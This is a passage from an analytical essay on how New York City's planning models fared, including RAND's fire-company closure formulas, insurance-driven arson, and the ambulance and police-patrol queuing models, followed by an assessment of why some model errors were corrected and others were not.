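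A small loss of fire protection could have a large effect in such a process. Suppose 100 fires start for ordinary reasons, and every ten fires lead to another five. The total, counting all later rounds, is 200. If slower or weaker crews raise the five to six, the total becomes 250. But if every ten fires lead to nine more, the total is 1,000, and raising the nine to 9.5 doubles it to 2,000. Much of the disagreement with RAND is about this multiplier. RAND's researchers estimated how much a fire crew's longer trip directly affected a fire and found the effect small, while the Wallaces were concerned with the later effects on the neighbourhood.

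The Wallaces compared the locations of the closures and staffing cuts with fire records from before and after. They found that the department had generally removed companies from areas with many fires, and that fires, losses and firefighters' workloads then got worse. Thomson also reports that they objected to the models' reliance on calculated travel time even though the city had records of deaths, injuries and damage.

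The city closed fire companies in neighbourhoods where fires were already rising, and it is reasonable to ask why. This does not prove that the closures caused the later fires, because fires might have kept rising even if every company had stayed. Testing the claim would require a comparison with similar neighbourhoods that had similar earlier trends but kept their companies.

The Wallaces have some support from inside the department. In March 1970 Charles Kirby, the chief responsible for the South Bronx, forecast a further rise in fires there. He thought the companies added in the late 1960s would handle much of the increase, but that only better housing and sanitation would address the causes. His report supports the view that the extra companies were temporarily limiting the damage. It also indicates that fires were already rising before the cuts.

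Flood put more of the blame on O'Hagan. According to O'Hagan Wolfe, Flood's book presents O'Hagan as an ambitious chief who closed second sections partly because the unions had wanted them. Flood's evidence included the workload of the companies left behind. Engine 46, for example, answered 40 per cent more working fires in the year its second section left and 90 per cent more over the next five years. Flood also quoted an aide who said that if O'Hagan disliked a model's result, he would make analysts "run it again and check".

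### The replies

O'Hagan Wolfe takes her evidence on deaths from the RAND researchers' 1980 exchange with the Wallaces, which included *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. The Wallaces had projected 340 civilian deaths for 1976, and she puts the actual number at 289. The city miscounted the 1976 deaths, as newspapers reported in 1977, and she does not say whether 289 is the corrected figure. The projection was probably too high, but one missed forecast is weak evidence against a theory about several years of fires.

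She also cites a study in which deaths fell from 6.1 per thousand fires in 1958–71 to 5.4 in 1972–78. This is useful evidence that the average fire did not become more deadly after the cuts, but it does not rebut the Wallaces' main claim that the cuts increased the number of fires. More fires could lead to more deaths even if the number of deaths per fire stayed the same.

O'Hagan Wolfe is more convincing on some of Flood's facts. Flood wrote that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Census tables show that 836 was the number of homes, which rose to 1,009. She also shows that of the 12 second sections and similar units Flood discussed, seven closed and five moved or became new companies. One of those five, the second section of Ladder 27, became Ladder 58 at the same address. Flood's count of "working fires" gave a burning rubbish pile the same weight as a burning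 apartment house, so a rise in the count is a poor measure of lost homes.

The annual reports that she reproduces also help to identify which fires increased. These are the figures for fires in Bronx buildings.

| | 1969 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant or partly vacant and deteriorating | 1,885 | 4,130 | 4,613 | 3,473 |
| Other buildings | 9,052 | 9,608 | 9,383 | 8,647 |
| Total | 10,937 | 13,738 | 13,996 | 12,120 |

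Nearly 90 per cent of the increase between 1969 and 1976 was in the first group. The true share may be lower, because the 1969 report calls these buildings simply "vacant" and may have left out partly vacant ones. Even so, abandonment seems to have been central to the rise, which fits both the Wallaces' explanation and one based on landlords better than it fits the idea that slower crews caused a general increase in fires.

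The total then fell to about 10,000 in 1978, although the city had not restored most of the companies it had closed. Perhaps the number of companies mattered less than the Wallaces thought, or perhaps the most vulnerable buildings had already burned.

### The "benign neglect" memo and planned shrinkage

RAND's fire data had reached Washington before any of these closures. In January 1970 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had also promoted Forrester's work in the White House, sent President Nixon a memo suggesting that the issue of race could benefit from a period of "benign neglect". He wrote that New York's fire alarms had risen from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, mainly in poor Black neighbourhoods, and that "a great many" of the fires were "more or less deliberately set".

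Wallace and Wallace report that files released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit contain extensive correspondence between Moynihan and RAND's fire researchers. The researchers sent him an appendix that called alarms a "leading indicator of social change" and described deliberate fires as one of the fastest-growing types of alarm in slums. Moynihan's memo later called fires a "leading indicator" of "social pathology", and the similar wording makes it very likely that he used the appendix.

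The number of alarms was a bad measure of arson. Of the 239,318 alarms in 1969, only 20 per cent were for fires in buildings. Another 30 per cent were false, 20 per cent were for rubbish fires, and the rest included car fires, brush fires and other emergencies. A count of alarms also cannot show whether a tenant, a landlord or faulty wiring started a fire. Moynihan still blamed residents in 1978, when, as a senator, he said that people in the South Bronx did not want housing or they would not burn it down.

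The Wallaces interpret "benign neglect" as a policy of withdrawing services from poor minority neighbourhoods. The memo passage they reproduce recommends less talk about race and more attention to Black progress, and does not mention closing fire companies. The link from RAND's data to the memo is well supported, but the link from the memo to New York's closures is speculation. The closures began almost three years after the memo, under a city budget order.

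The Wallaces make a similar argument about "planned shrinkage". In 1976 Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, proposed speeding up population loss in declining areas so that the city could eventually concentrate its service cuts there. All four rounds of closures came before this proposal. But the Wallaces point out that in the city's 1969 master plan, planners already expected residents to leave at least two-thirds of the homes in one South Bronx district within five years, and welcomed the space for industry. So some planners saw an opportunity in the area's decline. That does not show that the Fire Department closed companies to cause it, and O'Hagan gave a different reason under oath.

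### Buildings worth more burned than rented

Historians have recently paid more attention to insurance. Insurers had long charged high prices for poor coverage in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and after the 1967 uprising in Detroit they threatened to leave inner cities. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* explains that Congress responded in 1968 with Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR), a programme for owners whom private insurers had refused. In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues that landlords then set the most destructive fires to collect insurance. Temple University (2025) summarises the argument as covering 1968 to the early 1980s.

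The problem was what Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* calls the "insurance gap". FAIR plans often based payouts on the cost of replacing a building, minus depreciation. An old apartment house that will earn its owner $3,000 a year, after expenses, for another ten years is worth at most $30,000 to the owner. If the policy pays $60,000, the owner gets at least twice as much from a fire as from keeping the building. Federal rules also stopped FAIR plans from refusing a building because of its neighbourhood. Insurers shared the losses, so no single company had much reason to look closely at an application.

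A 1973 *Chicago Tribune* investigation found slum landlords who had insured their buildings for 20 to 30 times what they had paid for them. In one case, witnesses told police that "painters" had carried containers of flammable liquid into a building three days before it burned. The owner's claim of $24,922 "was paid without question".

Ansfield calls the evidence against landlords "unequivocal", in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* Landlords had a clear motive, but it is impossible to tell from New York's fire statistics how many fires they set. Investigators found arson in 3,600 to 4,600 fires a year from 1972 to 1977. A senior fire official estimated that arson actually caused 25 to 40 per cent of fires in buildings, or 12,750 to 20,400 fires in 1977. These numbers include fires set by tenants, teenagers and thieves as well as landlords.

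### A comparison across 26 cities

In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) measured what happened to housing and left aside the question of who lit each fire. They could not simply compare buildings with and without FAIR policies, because good records do not exist and owners who needed the policies were probably already in worse neighbourhoods.

Ellen and colleagues used old city directories to find which neighbourhoods had lost nearby property insurers between 1940 and 1967, and so were more likely to need FAIR. They gave offices less weight the farther away they were, so an office half a mile away had about 14 per cent of its full weight. They then followed about 6,000 census tracts from 1950 to 1990 and counted the homes built before 1940 that were still there.

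Their method, called a triple difference, combines three comparisons: before and after 1968, between neighbourhoods that had lost insurers and others in the same city that had not, and between states that adopted FAIR by 1970 and states that did not. The numbers in this made-up example are average changes in old homes per tract.

| | Lost insurers | Kept insurers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR states | −450 | −120 | −330 |
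| Other states | −130 | −100 | −30 |

Neighbourhoods that lost insurers might have declined faster anyway. The estimate of this extra decline, in the second row, is 30 homes. Subtracting 30 from 330 leaves 300 homes as the estimated effect of FAIR.

The estimated loss was 313 homes per affected tract, or 29.8 per cent of the average 1950 housing stock. About a third of the effect had appeared by 1970, before New York's closures, and nearly 90 per cent by 1980. Rental and multi-family buildings accounted for most of the losses, as one would expect if landlords were responding to the payouts. Ellen and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis with neighbourhoods that had lost law firms instead of insurers, which makes general business decline a less likely explanation.

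The method still assumes that, without FAIR, the gap between the two kinds of neighbourhood would have changed in the same way in both groups of states. The gaps changed similarly from 1950 to 1960, but something else that happened only in the FAIR states during the 1970s could still have affected the result. The evidence on fires is weaker. Cities in FAIR states had about 32 per cent more building fires after 1968 than expected, but this figure came from comparing whole cities, and the economists described it only as a possible association.

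### Why the losses cannot be divided

The figure of 313 homes is an average for affected tracts across many cities, not an estimate for the Bronx. It covers homes lost through neglect as well as arson, and includes the effects on neighbouring buildings. In the Bronx, insurer withdrawal correlated only moderately with later FAIR policies (0.39).

Ellen and colleagues did not include fire-company closures or crew sizes in their main analysis. Insurers had withdrawn from the South Bronx and northern Brooklyn, where fires were common and fire protection was also under strain. If the fire-service cuts led to the loss of homes in those tracts, the method would attribute some of New York's losses to the FAIR programme. Comparing New York with states outside the programme would not remove this error unless their cities had made similar cuts in similar places. The overall result holds when any one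 city is left out, so New York alone does not explain it, but this check does not separate the causes of losses within New York.

The two causes could also have made each other worse. A landlord might start a fire for the insurance, and a depleted fire crew might then fail to stop it from spreading to the building next door. These invented numbers show how this interaction affects any attempt to divide the blame.

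| Conditions | Fires |
|---|---|
| Neither generous insurance nor fire cuts | 100 |
| Generous insurance only | 140 |
| Fire cuts only | 110 |
| Both | 180 |

With both the insurance and the cuts, there are 80 extra fires. Removing only the insurance would prevent 70 of them, and removing only the cuts would prevent 40. These add up to more than 80 because some fires needed both causes, so even perfect data would not produce a single correct percentage for each cause.

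There is fairly strong evidence that FAIR sped up the loss of old housing across American cities, and it is reasonable to infer that it did so in the Bronx. It is also reasonable to infer that the cuts made the fires there worse, particularly given the smaller crews, but nobody has measured the effect convincingly. The claim that RAND's formulas burned down the Bronx goes well beyond the evidence, because the fires were rising before the closures and the borough permanently lost few companies. A better test would compare New York neighbourhoods that had similar insurance, housing and earlier fire trends but differed in whether they lost companies or crew members.

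## Ambulance and police models: cases that went better

New York also used models to decide where ambulances should wait and how many patrol cars each police precinct needed. Like the fire models, they used response time as a proxy, and the police model came from the same RAND institute and used its square-root law. What the models had in common cannot, by itself, explain why the fire closures turned out worse.

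### Moving ambulances away from hospitals

New York's ambulances answered 600,000 calls in 1968, and the number was growing by about 10 per cent a year. The ambulances waited at hospitals, and some had to drive five miles to reach a patient. For one Brooklyn hospital district, officials were considering a satellite garage in the middle of the area with the most calls.

E. S. Savas, a former IBM analyst who had become deputy city administrator in New York, used a computer simulation to compare several changes in the number and location of the city's ambulances. It was the first simulation the city had used to help make a decision. In *Simulation and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of New York's Emergency Ambulance Service*, Savas (1969) concluded that redistributing the ambulances could improve the service at low cost.

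A made-up example shows why. Suppose most patients live two miles from the hospital. An ambulance based there drives two miles to the patient and two miles back. An ambulance based at a garage half a mile from the typical patient drives half a mile to the patient, two miles to the hospital and about two miles back to the garage. It drives slightly farther in total, but the patient waits for it to travel only half a mile instead of two.

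According to Green and Kolesar, the simulation predicted a substantial improvement, and the city opened a satellite in the district as a trial. The study also led to a broader recommendation. Because ambulances did not need to start from a hospital, the city could dispatch them centrally, spread them through each district and move them as demand changed. The city began stationing ambulances at the kerbside and was still doing so in 2004.

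Ronald Holloway, the doctor who ran the city's emergency medical service, gave a more mixed account in *New York City's Experience in Improving Ambulance Service* (1972). He credited Savas with giving impetus to 17 outposts. But in their enthusiasm officials had picked some sites that failed because they lacked proper facilities for crew and vehicle, a problem that could not be found by simulating travel times. The service then set stricter criteria and put most outposts in health department buildings, where it paid no rent. Holloway attributed the service's improvements mainly to his own staff and less to studies from City Hall. He had an interest in crediting his staff, but no reason to flatter the modellers.

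Holloway thought the number of calls per ambulance mattered more than distance. The evening shift had more than twice as many calls as the night shift but only about a quarter more ambulances, so the service moved 13 ambulances from night to evening. The last two columns of this table are rough calculations from Holloway's figures, assuming that runs take half an hour and that each ambulance is busy independently of the others.

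| Shift | Ambulances | Calls | Share of time each is out | Chance the nearest two are both out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, before | 109 | 660 | 38% | 14% |
| Evening, after | 122 | 660 | 34% | 11% |
| Night, before | 88 | 310 | 22% | 5% |
| Night, after | 75 | 310 | 26% | 7% |

Night-time patients would have been slightly worse off, but across both shifts the number of calls made when the two nearest ambulances were already out would have fallen from about 110 a day to 96, at no extra cost.

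In a separate experiment, three nurses answered doubtful calls and screened out at least 75 in a day shift, about as many as 15 ambulances would have handled. Holloway did not report whether any of those callers turned out to need an ambulance.

The RAND institute advised other cities on ambulances but never studied New York's. In *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, Walker (1974) estimated that Washington could cut its average ambulance response time by half a minute, and some response times at busy periods by two minutes or more. New York still uses the approach. Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026) describes new simulation tools that will let the Fire Department, which now runs the ambulances, test changes before making them.

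### Calls, busy cars and waiting callers

Police departments had often divided patrol cars among precincts with "hazard" formulas, which added up factors such as crime rates, arrests and area using hand-picked weights. Commanders could not tell from a precinct's score how long callers there would wait. New York's senior officers wanted a method they could justify to outsiders, and RAND's Jan Chaiken and Peter Dormont designed the Patrol Car Allocation Model, or PCAM.

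PCAM used queuing theory. Suppose a precinct gets four calls an hour and each keeps a car busy for 30 minutes. On average two cars are busy. If calls came exactly every 15 minutes, two cars would be enough and nobody would wait. Real calls come in bunches, so the precinct needs spare cars. In the simplest version of the model, the average wait is

W = P × s / (c − a)

Here *c* is the number of cars, *a* is the average number busy, *s* is the average time a call takes and *P* is the chance that a caller finds every car busy.

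| Cars | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 13.3 minutes |
| 4 | 17% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 6% | 0.6 minutes |

Adding a fourth car saves callers almost 11 minutes on average, while adding a fifth saves only two more. A department can therefore gain by moving a car from a precinct with plenty of cars to one with barely enough. PCAM could calculate the fewest cars needed to meet a chosen standard, or allocate a fixed number of car-hours. It put urgent calls first, included travel time and allowed for meals, repairs and other work, which took up as much as 60 per cent of patrol time in some cities.

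More than 40 departments used the model, and New York relied on it to decide where to cut patrols during the financial crisis of the 1970s. Chaiken surveyed users of this and five other emergency-service models in 1977 and reported the results in the National Bureau of Standards workshop proceedings. Every agency that had changed its operations because of a model had first tried to check some of the output against its own records. In Toledo, PCAM's travel times were within about six seconds of the real ones, which the police analyst there called "Close enough!" In Edmonton, the predicted queues looked unrealistic, and the police put the model aside until they could change its equations.

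Chaiken had helped to design PCAM and could only guess what had happened in agencies that did not reply, so the survey probably overstates the models' success. The Edmonton reply is still good evidence that some users were willing to reject a result. Chaiken thought local analysts checked the models because a police chief or city council would not act on numbers nobody had shown to be trustworthy.

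### The calls that needed several cars

PCAM treated every call as a job for one car. In New York, about 30 per cent of calls drew two or more cars. The department tried to allow for this by raising the call rate in the model, which worked fairly well while it had plenty of cars. After the city shrank the force in the late 1970s, real delays were much longer than predicted. The department could easily see the error because its dispatching computer recorded when an operator entered each call and when a car was sent.

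Raising the call rate accounts for the extra work but not for the difficulty of getting several cars at once. If two of a precinct's three cars are busy when a call comes in that needs two, the dispatcher holds the free car idle until another is available, and every other caller waits behind this one. This happens more often when there are fewer cars.

The department asked Peter Kolesar, who had worked on the fire models, to review PCAM. He brought in Linda Green, a Columbia colleague who had worked out the mathematics of queues in which a customer may need several servers. Green's *A Multiple Dispatch Queueing Model of Police Patrol Operations* (1984) added priorities and let the user enter the chance that each type of call would need one, two or more cars. *A Comparison of the Multiple Dispatch and M/M/c Priority Queueing Models* (1984) found that no simple adjustment to the old method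 was reliable across a wide range of conditions, and that the adjustment of raising the call rate performed worst.

Green and Kolesar (1989), in *Testing the Validity of a Queueing Model of Police Patrol*, then compared the new model with measurements from ten weekday shifts in three precincts. The table gives average delays in minutes. The two one-car columns apply the standard formula to those measurements, first with the measured call rate and then with a higher rate to account for the extra cars.

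| Precinct | Average cars available | One-car formula | With call rate raised | Green's model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26th (Manhattan) | 3.30 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 24.9 | 8.3 |
| 50th (Bronx) | 4.21 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 77th (Brooklyn) | 5.95 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 13.3 |

All the predictions interpolate between whole numbers of cars. For the 77th Precinct, Green and Kolesar printed 48.3 minutes instead of 11.8, apparently because they swapped the weights for five and six cars. With the corrected figure, their model looks considerably better than it did in their table.

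Both one-car methods predicted delays that were too short in every precinct, as the department had complained. Green's model was much closer in the Bronx and Brooklyn but three times too high in Manhattan. It predicted a delay there of 34 minutes with three cars and under five minutes with four, and the actual number of cars kept moving between roughly three and four. So the test supports the reason for the correction better than it supports any particular prediction. Green and Kolesar admitted that ten days was not an adequate test and wished they had pushed the department harder for a longer one.

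The test also revealed a delay that the model left out. Of 84 very urgent calls that came in when a car seemed to be free, 39 waited at least two minutes because dispatchers were slow to assign one. Better screens and less radio traffic would have been a cheaper remedy than more patrol cars. The researchers learned of the delay only because they spent time in the dispatching room.

RAND distributed the revised PCAM to 46 departments. A client could evidently still want a sound model just to justify a policy. In New York, the mayor's office had also wanted Green's model for a study, commissioned in 1981, of replacing two-officer cars with one-officer cars. Green and Kolesar found that the city would need about 40 per cent more cars to keep delays the same, but 30 per cent fewer officers. They recommended a trial in a few precincts because they worried that the radio system could not send backup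 fast enough to keep a lone officer safe. By their account, the mayor's office wanted to claim savings before an election. When they refused to endorse a broad programme, it withheld part of their pay and threatened to sue for the model so that another analyst could use it. The police union then demanded a guarantee of enough cars, the city refused, and the talks collapsed.

### The evening shift that police did not adopt

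New York's patrol officers worked eight-hour shifts starting at midnight, 8 a.m. or 4 p.m., but these shifts did not match the pattern of calls. In the 1980 records that Green and Kolesar studied, calls peaked near the end of the evening shift, were still close to the peak at midnight and fell to their lowest point around 4 a.m.

A shift can have enough cars on average and still leave callers waiting in its first hours. Suppose a precinct can handle eight calls an hour. Ten an hour come in between midnight and 2 a.m., and four an hour after that. The average over an eight-hour shift is 5.5, but by 2 a.m. four callers are waiting. Green and Kolesar found the same effect when they simulated the 77th Precinct's night shift with real arrival times. With four cars, the average delay was 48 minutes, compared with 16 when they assumed a steady flow of calls.

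Mayor Lindsay's staff had noticed the mismatch before RAND arrived. They proposed a "fourth platoon", an extra shift that would overlap the existing ones at the busiest time. RAND's researchers drew up a version in their first year with the police, but only the mayor's office was interested. The Police Department was facing a corruption scandal and accusations of brutality, and it associated RAND with a mayor who had tried to impose civilian review of complaints. Its contract with RAND lapsed.

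When the work resumed in 1974, the researchers documented the mismatch more thoroughly and produced more flexible schedules. Senior commanders never seriously considered them, and the department formally dropped the idea after the police union won a court case. The department later brought back a smaller fourth platoon staffed by volunteers. In 2004 its planning director still wanted someone to study a better shift pattern.

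Both services had good evidence of an evening peak, but the police plan needed the consent of the commanders and the union, who could block it. They were not objecting to the data, so better data would not have changed the outcome. The ambulance service had made a similar change with little more than a table of calls by shift.

Almost all of this history comes from Green and Kolesar, and Kolesar helped design the rejected schedules. They say little about the union's reasons. An evening shift is hard on officers with families, and a model that minimises callers' delays does not account for that. The plan was probably good for callers, but the officers may still have had good reasons to oppose it.

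### Why mistakes were easier to correct

The police could soon check PCAM's main prediction against their records of the delay for every call, whereas fire deaths were rare and a highway forecast might take twenty years to fail. It also helped that the ambulance and police models answered narrow questions, such as how many cars a precinct needed to keep delays below a certain level. This mattered less, because the fire models' questions were narrow too.

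Mistakes were also easier to undo. In the 1980s the department ran PCAM every month, so it could move a badly placed patrol car at the next revision. The ambulance service could give up an outpost that had no room for the crew. The city could reopen a fire company too, but it could not restore buildings that had burned in the meantime. A caller who waited half an hour for the police may still have been hurt, but the ability to revise placements limited how long the same mistake could continue.

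The feedback covered delays but not what happened to the people who called. Neither Savas's study nor PCAM established how many lives a faster response saved. Holloway considered good care from the crew even more important than speed, and he lengthened their training from 160 hours to 240.

Checking also depended on having people who understood the model. In *On the validity and utility of queueing models of human service systems*, Green and Kolesar (1987) concluded that the accuracy of such models depends partly on how closely managers control the service and whether it has enough resources. A department making deep cuts therefore most needs to check its model when it has the least money for staff to do so. By 2004 New York's police had more officers and less crime, and used PCAM mainly to allocate new recruits. Between 30 and 40 per cent of emergency calls still drew several cars, but the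 planning office was not using the correction for this that the department had requested. The office no longer had anyone trained in operations research.

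## Which failures came from objectives, data or trust

The six cases differ most in how much the model affected what the city did and how soon anyone could tell it was wrong.

| Case | Objective used | What it left out | Main data gap | Influence on the decision | Who bore the loss | When the error could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban renewal | Clear the worst-scoring homes at a low net cost to the city | Tenants' losses and the value of cheap rent | Where displaced families went | Strong for the subsidy formula, slight for cost-benefit analysis | Displaced tenants and owners, disproportionately nonwhite | About two years, if someone interviewed the families |
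| Housing simulations | None; they forecast rents and buildings | A way to choose between plans | Older inventories to test against | Almost none | Mainly federal taxpayers | Not measurable with the data available |
| Chicago roads | Lowest total cost of building and driving | Neighbourhood losses | How much traffic new roads create | Strong on the 1962 plan, weak on what was built | People living along the routes | Years after a road opened |
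| Urban Dynamics | More jobs and skilled workers for each underemployed resident | People outside the city | How strongly housing attracts newcomers | Some in Lowell, little sign of any in Washington | Families kept out, where towns followed the advice | Decades |
| Fire-company closures | Short and fairly equal travel times | Deaths, spreading fires and crew sizes | What a minute's delay costs | Strong on where to cut, weak on how much | Residents of busy, mostly poor districts | Months for travel times, years for fires |
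| Ambulances and patrol cars | Short waits | Patients' survival and officers' working hours | Calls that need several cars | Strong on placement and numbers, none on police shifts | Callers who waited | Days to months |

### What correcting one fault would have changed

Urban renewal is the clearest case of a badly specified objective. The fault was in the subsidy formula, not in cost-benefit analysis, which came too late to have caused it. Better data alone would have changed little, because the net project cost still left out the losses of Boston's displaced families after researchers had found out what they were.

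If the law had counted household losses, the net cost in the example with a $6 million write-down and $2 million in household losses would have been $8 million. The city's one-third share would have risen from $2 million to about $2.7 million. The city would probably still have gone ahead, because nearby landowners gain $5 million, but it would have had to compensate the families. A better formula might therefore have reduced the harm much more than it reduced the clearance. Confidence in this verdict is high for the households' losses but only moderate for the choice of sites, because cities cleared blighted Black neighbourhoods more often than blighted white ones. Some officials may have used "blight" to defend choices they had made for other reasons.

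Correcting the housing simulations would not have saved or condemned many buildings (high confidence). It is less clear why the cities bought the simulations, but cheap federal money explains the purchase better than faith in the model does (moderate confidence). Szanton points to the price. San Francisco had to contribute a third of a programme costing about $1 million, and it could count existing offices and salaries towards its share. The elected supervisors therefore had little reason to ask whether the simulation would work. The planning department had lost many fights with the city's renewal agency and saw a chance to gain influence. When the output conflicted with officials' instincts, nobody could show that it was more accurate, and the city gave up on the simulation in 1968.

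Counting neighbourhood losses and induced traffic would have produced a smaller road plan in Chicago. The smaller plan would have saved few homes, because most of the early expressways were finished or under way before the plan, and politics and cost stopped much of the rest. It is very likely that these two omissions made the plan too large, but very uncertain whether they did serious damage in cities that borrowed the method.

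The main fault in Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* was its system boundary, which limited the objective to people inside the city. Confidence in this judgement is fairly high because models with wider boundaries gave different advice on training and job programmes. A wider boundary would probably have changed nothing in Washington, where the administration was already looking for arguments against its predecessor's programmes. The model seems to have served there as justification for a position already held, but confidence in this is low because no known decision depended on the model.

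The mayor's office set the savings that New York's fire department had to make, and a better formula would not have changed them. Jan Chaiken of RAND confirmed in the National Bureau of Standards' *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models* (1979) that the budget cut came first and that officials then turned to the models to decide how to carry it out. The choice of which companies to close did depend on the objective. If the department had minimised total travel to all fires and properly accounted for busy companies, it would probably have closed fewer companies in crowded districts. A misspecified objective is therefore the best explanation for where companies were closed, with moderate confidence. Confidence is low on how many buildings a better choice would have saved, because the formulas left out the cut in crew sizes and some landlords had reasons to want a fire.

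The patrol-car model very likely had a gap in its data about calls that needed several cars. Allowing for these calls brought the predicted delays much closer to the real ones in two of the three precincts tested. However, no correction to a model would have won over the opponents of the extra evening shift.

### Faults that work together

Testing one correction at a time can make a serious fault look harmless. In a version of the clinic example, the count misses 1,000 lodgers in the southern district, and everyone there, lodgers included, needs the clinic one and a half times as often as people elsewhere.

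| Correction | Average minutes to northern site | Average minutes to central site | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 13.0 | North |
| Count the lodgers | 12.7 | 13.2 | North |
| Count visits instead of residents | 12.7 | 13.2 | North |
| Both | 14.8 | 13.4 | Centre |

Correcting only the count or only the weights leaves the clinic where it is, but correcting both moves it. People missing from the count have no weight in the objective, however fair the weights are. In urban renewal, the objective also affected the data. The formula did not include tenants' losses, so local agencies had little reason to collect figures on them, and without those figures it was harder to argue for a new formula.

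Better data also can't always make up for the wrong objective. A fire department that wanted equal travel times would still close a company in the crowded district, even after counting how often companies there are busy.

Trust then slows correction, partly because checking a model takes so long. Brian Crissey, who studied policy models in the 1970s, told the National Bureau of Standards workshop that he had needed about six months to understand a natural-gas model with several thousand equations. He also described an "artichoke phenomenon", in which a model's builders add a part each time a critic complains that something is missing, until the model has so many spikes that no critic wants to handle it. New York's fire formulas were much simpler, but correction was slow there too. Wallace and Wallace obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973, and the field's own journal published their criticism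 in 1980, after all the main closures.

### The models that went unused

Many models seem never to have been consulted, so it makes little sense to blame overtrust for their effects. Chaiken cited a 1973 survey of federally funded civilian models in which at least a third, and perhaps two-thirds, never achieved their stated purpose of direct use in policy. In 1974 Michael Lawless interviewed 39 recipients of models meant for police, courts and prisons, and only 18 per cent had used them. Features of the model itself, such as its data requirements or programming language, were an obstacle in just 28 per cent of cases of nonuse. Often a single employee had pushed for the model and then become discouraged or been promoted.

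Even a well-known success may have informed decisions without anyone running the model. RAND's Jan Leendertse built a simulation of water quality in New York's Jamaica Bay. Szanton calls it a clear success and reports that the city consulted it about sewage treatment, airport runways and a hurricane barrier. Crissey's team asked officials about five decisions credited to the model and found that nobody had run it for any of them. Events had moved too fast to run it, so officials had asked Leendertse what he thought it would show.

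The two accounts may describe the same conversations, with Szanton crediting the model for Leendertse's advice. Crissey's version is more specific, and Szanton had run the institute that built the model. If Crissey is right, officials were trusting a man who had learned a lot about the bay by modelling it. That was probably sensible, but later critics can't rerun an expert's opinion as they could a program.

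The models that spread were usually simple. Chaiken followed six emergency-service models that RAND had documented for other cities. Users could adjust the two detailed simulations to fit almost any city, but no one used them after the first trials. People did use the four simpler models, including the one for patrol cars. Chaiken concluded that there was a trade-off between validity and usefulness.

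In the six cases, too, the calculations that most affected residents were a subsidy rule and a square-root formula, each short enough to fit on an index card. The large housing simulations mainly cost money. A reformer who worried only about big, opaque programs would have missed the rule and the formula.

### Models that defended a choice

Fire chiefs openly wanted support for their own judgement. By 1977, 73 cities and counties had used a fire-station program from Public Technology Inc., a non-profit. The program's first version calculated the smallest number of stations that would meet a city's travel-time requirements. Chiefs did not understand it, and they did not want a computer to pick their sites. They wanted it to show the advantages and disadvantages of sites they had chosen or, at least as often, to give their superiors "analytical justification" for an intuitive decision. The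 company rewrote the program to suit them.

This was not necessarily bad for residents, since a chief who has to show the travel times may discover that a favourite site is a poor one. But it means that the number of cities using a model is weak evidence of how many decisions the model changed.

Kraemer and King (1986), in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, distinguished "policy use", meant to improve the information behind a decision, from "political use", which includes defending a decision already made without the model. They found both among the federal government's economic and welfare models, and found that opponents could respond with their own models. In 1976, for example, the House Agriculture Committee built a simple forecast of food-stamp proposals because its conservatives thought the usual model had a liberal bias.

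Crissey gave another example, a proposed coal plant near Baltimore. The power company's consultants predicted cleaner air. Three other organisations modelled the plant, and some results differed significantly depending on whether the sponsor wanted it built. One dispute was over whether to include the dirty old plant next door, which is a choice of system boundary. Residents who want to contest a model usually cannot afford one of their own. The plaintiffs in *Towns v. Beame* had a two-day hearing, which was far too short to build a model.

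Justification and overtrust therefore overlap, because officials can defend a decision with a model they do not believe as long as somebody else believes it. In *Towns*, the judge accepted the city's evidence as scientific without testing its accuracy. More scepticism might not have changed the ruling, because the legal question was whether the city had discriminated by race, and an inaccurate formula can be racially neutral.

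### How well the critics' explanations fit

Hoos blamed the method's pretensions and the way companies sold it. Some consulting firms specialised in writing other companies' proposals. A rocket had to meet performance standards, but a company fulfilled a systems contract by delivering the study on time. If the client was disappointed, the company called the work a "first cut" and promised better information under a follow-on contract. San Francisco's simulation fits this account well, and one observer put the city's return at about three cents on the dollar. The account does not explain urban renewal, whose scores and subsidy formula lacked the simulation's glamour but did more harm. The ambulance and patrol-car models also count against blaming mathematics in general, which Hoos was careful not to do.

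Greenberger, Crenson and Crissey, in *Models in the Policy Process* (1976), examined the tension between modellers and policymakers over models of city services, the national economy and the whole world. Crissey later called policy models "mechanized opinion" because their builders must settle questions that experts still dispute. He wanted builders to start from the political debate and make every disputed assumption adjustable, much as Rider's fire model let officials choose between equal travel times and a low average travel time.

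The San Francisco simulation supports their explanation, since the people meant to use it could not have explained its results. The Fire Department is a harder case. Its chief helped choose the research topics, RAND's analysts spent much of their time in firehouses and dispatching centres, and the department later hired one of RAND's senior staff. This close relationship led the department to use the models, but it did not produce an estimate, before the first closures, of how longer trips would affect deaths and property losses.

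Szanton thought the main problem was the client, and called city governments "particularly weak and constrained users of any advice". His best evidence is a RAND study that correctly showed that New York had spare hospital beds and that building more hospitals would almost certainly be an expensive mistake. Political pressure kept construction going anyway. He also found that a third party had paid for every large failure he examined, whereas New York paid for most of the RAND institute's work itself.

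Urban renewal contradicts the first of these claims and supports the second. Cities had the power to clear hundreds of thousands of homes, and outside funding covered about two-thirds of the cost. They could buy simulations on similar terms.

Szanton's measure of success should also be read with caution, because he judged a proposal by whether the client could act on it, and help with implementation by whether the change happened. Majone and Quade (1980), in *Pitfalls of Analysis*, warned against relying on effectiveness alone, since good studies often had no visible effect and technically inadequate ones sometimes did. Szanton rated the fire project RAND's most effective work for the city and wrote that its results were clearly beneficial, but his section on it doesn't mention the closures.

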